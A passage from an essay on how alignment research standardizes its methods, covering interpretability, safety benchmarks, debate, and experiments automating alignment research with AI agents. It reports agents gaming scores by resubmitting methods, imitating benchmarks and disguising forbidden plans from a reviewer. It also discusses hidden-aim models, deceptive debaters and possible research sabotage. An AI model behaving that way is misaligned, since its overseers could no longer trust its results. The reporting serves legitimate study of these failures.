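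There is some evidence for this. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. They used autoencoders along with other techniques, such as searching the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

Another defence concerns the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that people had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features active on posts with a certain tag, such as "baseball", and inactive on other posts. They dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. Features labelled this way steered the larger Gemma model about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums, but not as well as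 a written instruction.

Jørgensen and Hansen accurately call this a partial rebuttal. AxBench started with a sample of concepts and tested whether autoencoders could handle them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with a large set of features and kept those that best matched a tag. Their result shows that some features do what their labels describe, but not that a researcher will find one for whatever concept she needs. They also found that the language model judging the responses sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to responses that plainly contained the concept.

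In 2026 sparse autoencoders look useful for exploring a model, but they no longer look like the foundation for understanding one. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves write that the early optimism has faded. They describe steering with features as a kind of controlled damage, more useful in research than in products.

### How quickly the field corrected itself

The negative comparisons came about a year and a half after the first results, and Google DeepMind changed its strategy within another nine months. The mouse leukaemia test, by contrast, remained standard for about thirty years. Interpretability researchers could move faster partly because their experiments are cheap. Google DeepMind had also released its autoencoders and models freely, so a Stanford group could test them without permission. And some of the people most invested in the method, including Rajamanoharan and Nanda, helped run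 the tests that went against it.

The correction could still have come sooner, because linear probes were already several years old in 2023 and somebody could have run the same comparison then. Wu and colleagues say that there was no benchmark for comparing these methods. Researchers did share a score for how well an autoencoder rebuilt its input, but they could keep improving it indefinitely without learning whether the autoencoder was worth using. This case supports the worry about standardizing a poor measure, but it counts against a general rule that divided fields should avoid benchmarks, since a good one would have ended the mistake earlier.

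The field may also have overcorrected, like the groups in Zollman's simulations that give up a good method too early, but this is harder to judge. The results from 2026 suggest that poor labels had made autoencoders look worse than they were. But enough people kept working on autoencoders to discover this, using the tools from Gemma Scope. As in the virus programme, the standard materials remained useful after the original hopes had faded.

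*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the shift to pragmatic interpretability but objects that the team never explains how researchers would notice if a proxy task stopped tracking the real goal. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter doubts that anyone can say in advance how the most important discoveries will help. Newton could hardly have predicted what mechanics would be used for. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep pursuing the older goal of understanding models. But not all of them should, because the proxy tasks exposed a problem that the older approach had missed.

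### Safety scores that mostly measured capability

Benchmarks for safety had already run into trouble over what they measured. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether safety scores contained any information beyond how capable a model was. They combined many models' results on general ability tests into a single capability score for each model. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. For $n$ models without ties, the usual measure is

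$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the rankings of five models differ only in the order of two neighbours, $\rho$ is 0.9.

Scores on several popular safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. TruthfulQA, for example, consists of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. A model that knows more will usually do better on it, whether or not it is more honest. Other benchmarks, such as those for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correlated weakly or even negatively with capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability.

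If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, they would probably have risen without any safety research. The benchmark can still be useful, since a more knowledgeable model may be safer in some respects. But because the field has few experienced researchers, there is good reason to have them work on something else.

Within a year, in March 2025, some of the same researchers published MASK, a better benchmark for honesty that separates it from knowledge. They first ask a model a neutral question to establish its belief, then give it a reason to say something else. The model counts as lying only if it contradicts its first answer, so ignorance isn't penalized. Larger models showed more knowledge but no more honesty. This quick fix is encouraging, but it required someone to doubt that the existing scores measured honesty, and developers can still report the older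 scores. Correlations found in 2024 models may also not hold for current ones.

### The UK institute's subproblems

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and funds safety research, is trying to standardize problems much smaller than alignment. Under a plan published in May 2025, its alignment team sketches a complete argument that a future AI system would be safe, looks for gaps in the argument, and restates each gap as a problem for specialists in an existing field, such as economics or the theory of computation. The team then funds people who have never worked on alignment to solve these problems in parallel. In July 2025, the institute and several partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund that started with about £15 million.

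The team's first detailed sketch used debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a less capable judge. The sketch's argument has four steps: the system has become good at debating, this makes it mostly honest, it will stay about as honest once people are using it, and its users can tolerate occasional mistakes. One gap is in the second step, because a dishonest debater might construct an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it contains an error but can't find it. In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules for debate and proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without using much more computation than the dishonest one.

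This approach borrows exemplars from other fields. Complexity theorists already agree on what counts as a proof, so they can judge one another's work without asking an alignment researcher. The few people who understand the whole problem only have to state the subproblems and decide whether the solutions matter. This addresses the shortage of supervisors, although stating a subproblem well still takes a Connector.

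The plan resembles that of the Special Virus Cancer Program, whose managers also worked backwards from the result they wanted. Solving the subproblems will make a system safer only if the overall argument is sound. If debate doesn't make systems honest, a theorem about debate might still interest complexity theorists, much as the virus programme produced useful by-products. Unlike the virus programme, which told its contractors what to assume about the cause of cancer, the institute publishes its argument with the gaps marked and funds several approaches. That should make a wrong framing easier to notice, though it is too early to know whether it will.

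### A code for research conduct

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes standardizing how alignment researchers support their claims while leaving them largely free to choose their problems. Its code has eight principles, including reporting failures, matching the strength of a claim to its evidence and having somebody else try to break important results. A reviewer scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. The requirements grow with the stakes. An exploratory paper mainly has to label its conjectures clearly and list its uncertainties, while a claim that supports the release of an AI system has to meet all eight principles.

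Some results are dangerous or confidential, so the code has four levels of disclosure, from full publication to delayed release. Researchers who withhold something must publicly record this and give a date or condition for reconsidering. To discourage superficial compliance, Navaie suggests choosing some of the most important claims by lottery for independent checking.

The evidence that the field needs such a code is suggestive but thin. In a pilot for which Navaie alone coded ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Finding none in ten is compatible with up to about 28 percent of alignment papers citing such a check.

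A separate audit scored eight well-known papers, and a second coder scored three of them. The two coders agreed on 83 percent of scores, which shows that people can apply the rubric with some consistency. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the reported averages range from 0 to 1 on the two-point scale. The eighth principle changes from "epistemic hygiene" to "decision relevance" partway through the paper. Nobody has yet tested whether higher-scoring papers are more reliable.

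Rules of conduct carry less risk of lock-in than a problem framing. A researcher who thinks alignment means obedience and one who thinks it means good values can both report their failed experiments. But the code isn't entirely neutral, because it is based on the assumption that alignment researchers mainly have to show that a system will not do something terrible, even in the worst case. That fits testing a model for deception better than developing a theory of agency.

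The code might have shortened the detour into sparse autoencoders. Under the code, a paper gets full marks for matching its claims to its evidence only if it compares its method with suitable alternatives, which would have encouraged people to try linear probes earlier. The code's most demanding requirement, independent verification, would take a lot of time from the field's few senior researchers. But repeating an experiment from complete instructions, data and source code is among the easier research tasks to make routine, and junior researchers could do much of it.

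## Experiments in handing alignment research to AI agents

An AI agent here means a language model that can search the web, write and run code, and work towards a goal for hours or days. When an agent completes a piece of research with little expert supervision, that piece has become routine, whatever the state of the field's theory. Experiments with agents can therefore test the strong claim that no research can become routine before a field shares a paradigm. They are in one way easier to interpret than experiments with junior researchers, who may pick up unwritten skills from a mentor, as the builders of the TEA laser did. An agent's instructions are all in files, so people can check how much help it had beyond its training.

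### Ten failures and their scores

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to retrain a language model to misbehave less. Chen did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time.

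| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request because the user has disguised it |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Acquires things covertly or does harm for a needless advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
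| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Each run followed the same steps:

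1. Four agents surveyed the literature on the failure and wrote a shared summary.
2. Each of five other agents read the summary and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent spent about 30 minutes training a small, freely available model on one graphics chip.
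5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could read it.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving.

For each failure, they tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks at once. If the untrained model scores $s_0$ on a benchmark with a maximum of 1, and the trained model scores $s$, the method has closed a fraction

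$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$, which favours methods that work on every benchmark. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third scores 40 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

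The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept one additional benchmark secret from the agents. On all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model's score on this hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and to nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement didn't generalize, so it mattered that people had already measured each failure in several ways.

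People had made nearly all the choices that defined success. Chen and colleagues picked the ten failures because they were already widely studied and might plausibly appear in a deployed model. They also decided which losses of ability to forbid and which public benchmarks to use. Other researchers had built these benchmarks for many of the failures, such as MASK for deception. In the first published version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version replaces this with "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", and its title limits the claim to well-characterized failures. The new wording is better because fallible humans built the benchmarks.

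### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

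Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents revised theirs constantly. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. A researcher who had seen that her method made the model worse at mathematics would probably have adjusted it.

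The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the top-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas using the same scores, or compare their unrevised ideas with the agents' first proposals.

A second experiment is more relevant to the shortage of supervisors. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. So the agents didn't need an experienced researcher to tell them which method to try first, though the agents in both groups had read the same survey of earlier human work. An agent cost about \$4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned \$150 an hour.

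The agents needed supervision. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Other cheating attempts involved building training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguising a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts. But the reviewer and the agents ran on the same model, so they may have had some of the same blind spots.

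### Anthropic's other experiments

Anthropic had published two similar projects earlier in the year. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that retrains models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and certain jailbreaks with minimal human intervention. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) described agents working on a more open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic explained in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it is interested in such work because AI models already help to build their successors, so alignment research may fall behind unless they can speed it up too.

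The measure in the April experiment was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{trained}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

where $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's performance and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. An unofficial summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, puts the human result at 0.23 after seven days and the agents' at 0.97 after five more, for about \$18,000. Wen and colleagues concluded that automating "this kind of research" is already practical. But the score exists only because somebody knows the correct answers. People supervising a system that really was more capable than they are would often have no such ceiling to measure against.

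In a test closer to real use, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 percent on a Petri audit, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72 percent. The comparison favors Sonnet 5, because it was trying to raise the score on that same audit.

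### Two questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse on open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took research questions from two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public. For each question, agents had six days, \$3,000 of model use and rented graphics chips. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

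One question, an alignment question from the UK AI Security Institute, was whether people can break a language model's "persona" down into separate traits, and measure and control these by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model trained on tables of data has become inaccurate because the new data differ from the old. The authors rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1.

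The agents handled the engineering well, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' literature reviews impressed the authors, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own.

The agents' problems began when early results were disappointing. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when those tests failed. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it committed to a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

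Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over, and both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. The agents could easily get criticism but couldn't tell which criticisms were fatal. In alignment employers' terms, they did an Iterator's work well but lacked a Connector's judgment.

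Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. This agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its whole budget in about two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses.

The experiment covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. The experiment is good evidence that these agents fell short, but weaker evidence of why. The team disagrees about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgment or "epistemic lock-in".

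Both experiments used Opus 4.8, so the model's general ability can't explain the difference in their results, but the standards were different. Chen and colleagues' agents had to beat an untrained model and some unrevised ideas, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to convince experts that their work deserved publication. Nobody asked experts to judge whether the methods for reducing sycophancy deserved publication.

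### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in its own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

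By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

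There is a little evidence that agents save experts some time. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

OpenAI sells the product it measured here. It used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and it counted managers and people who build infrastructure as "researchers". It calls its measurements preliminary and says some of the figures are hard to interpret. Still, the figures on interventions and planning make the agents look less independent, so OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them.

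### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), had already argued that automation depends on how well people can evaluate the output. If they can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI on their verdicts or keep adjusting it until the work is good. If they can't, the AI may learn to please or fool them. He sorted research into three kinds:

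- In "number-go-up" research, people ask whether a measurement has improved.
- In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data, or whether the mathematics is right.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they have little to rely on besides thinking about it.

Carlsmith uses "normal science" more loosely than Kuhn. He applies it to research with experiments or proofs that people can check, even if they don't take a framework for granted. He thinks much of alignment research fits this description and is fairly optimistic about automating that part. His plan is to automate the empirical work first, then use large amounts of it to get better at evaluating the rest. For instance, automated researchers could test whether a debate between two AI systems helps a human judge, or whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check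 still does so on slightly harder ones.

Chen and colleagues' experiment belongs to the first kind, and the agents did well. Kirgis and colleagues' questions are closer to the second. The agents did badly on them, but the evaluation worked, since both reviewers were confident in their verdicts. So being able to evaluate research doesn't mean that agents can already do it. Evaluation gives people a way to train better agents, but each verdict took an expert a lot of time. Carlsmith lists the shortage of alignment experts and of examples of good work among the ways his plan could fail.

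The most detailed objection is *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that automated research will contain undetected systematic errors, and that people may combine even correct results into overconfident assessments of safety. They expect this to be worse than with human researchers, for four reasons. Training agents against human reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and may offer arguments that people can't follow. Finally, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues accept much of this argument, and chose problems with benchmarks partly to avoid these difficulties.

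Another objection is that research on making AI more capable will always be easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can eventually check capabilities results against revenue, and they can repeat a failed training run. If they wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, they may not get a second try. Carlsmith agrees that the stakes differ, but he replies that other sciences, and capabilities research itself, also involve judgments that no simple score captures, so developers have commercial reasons to solve much of the evaluation problem. That is plausible for ordinary mistakes but less reassuring if an AI system deliberately sabotages the research, which Carlsmith treats separately because it demands much stricter evaluation.

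### Whether people had already supplied an exemplar

Alignment researchers still disagreed about fundamentals in August 2026, yet AI agents did some of their work for \$4 an hour. This is good evidence, though not proof, against the strong claim that research needs a shared paradigm before it can be made routine. The speech-recognition contests are evidence of the same kind.

But the agents may have succeeded only because people had already supplied a local exemplar, and the methods the agents chose support this. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a method that human researchers had published in 2023. On power seeking, 95 percent trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, another established technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from the sycophancy experiment, the agents closed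 20.7 percent of the gap, down from 29.4 percent. There was only one run per condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Even the agents without the survey had exemplars to draw on, because Opus 4.8 was probably trained on many of the same papers.

Kirgis and colleagues' detector question complicates this explanation. It came with exemplars too, since researchers had already published several detectors and had a standard way to measure them. The agent's own method beat two of these on artificial data, but on real data it scored only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. So exemplars weren't enough, and the successful agents also got a score soon after each attempt that covered nearly everything they had to achieve. The detector agent could measure how well its detector worked, but it had no measure of whether it had answered the question.

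An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving agents one problem with a score but no literature, and another with a rich literature but no score. Until someone runs it, the evidence fits the view that agents need people to supply a trustworthy score at least as well as it fits the view that they need an exemplar. The weak claim is about lasting knowledge, so methods that are a few weeks old can't test it.

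### Cheap execution and the choice of problems

If agents make research cheap only where a score exists, they may draw effort towards whatever researchers can already score. They could also have the opposite effect, by making rival framings of the problem cheaper to try. Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) discuss both possibilities in Kuhn's terms in *The Denario project*, which describes a system of agents that can produce a research paper in about 30 minutes for about \$4. They warn of "perpetual normal science", in which agents trained on the existing literature keep extending it, and report that their own system had difficulty proposing new questions. But they also think that researchers will try more risky ideas when failure costs so little.

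When AI agents take over execution, an expert can try new framings faster, but work on existing benchmarks can speed up even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trying a new framing takes an expert 100 hours of judgment, to devise a measure and decide whether the results mean anything, and 900 hours of execution. Testing one more method on an existing benchmark takes 5 hours of judgment and the same 900 hours of execution. An expert who does everything herself needs 1,000 hours for the new framing and 905 for the extra method, so the new framing takes about 10 percent longer. If agents do all the execution, she needs 100 hours for the new framing and 5 for the extra method. She can try ten times as many new framings as before, but each one takes as much of her time as testing twenty extra methods.

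So when research takes less work to carry out, researchers can more easily escape a wrong framing, but they also have a stronger reason to stay in it. A funder who sets aside expert time for new framings would get much more from that time than before. If funders don't do this, researchers who need publications will probably choose the twenty extra methods.

Chen and colleagues' results show that a problem may be hard to notice from benchmark scores alone. The variety of the agents' ideas was unrelated to their scores, so a laboratory that looked only at scores would see no reason to encourage it. But variety is most valuable when the score is wrong. Aviation has had a similar problem. Crews have flown aircraft into the ground while the autopilot did what its specification required, and testing autopilots against the specification could not have revealed the danger. Researchers who studied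 pilots pointed out that crews sometimes misunderstood which mode the autopilot was in.

Trials that take little effort to run can also discredit a good framing. Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after weak tests, and a field that believed such results would drop good approaches too early, like the researchers in Zollman's simulations. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues also worry that an agent may wrongly decide a result is uninteresting. Ten copies of one model don't provide ten independent checks, so a field would need different models, or people, to rerun the important experiments that failed.

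The best way to make new framings easier to develop would be to reduce the hours of judgment they require. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that agents could work on. If it worked, a failure that nobody can measure today could become a routine problem fairly quickly. Somebody would still have to notice the failure and recognize that it matters.
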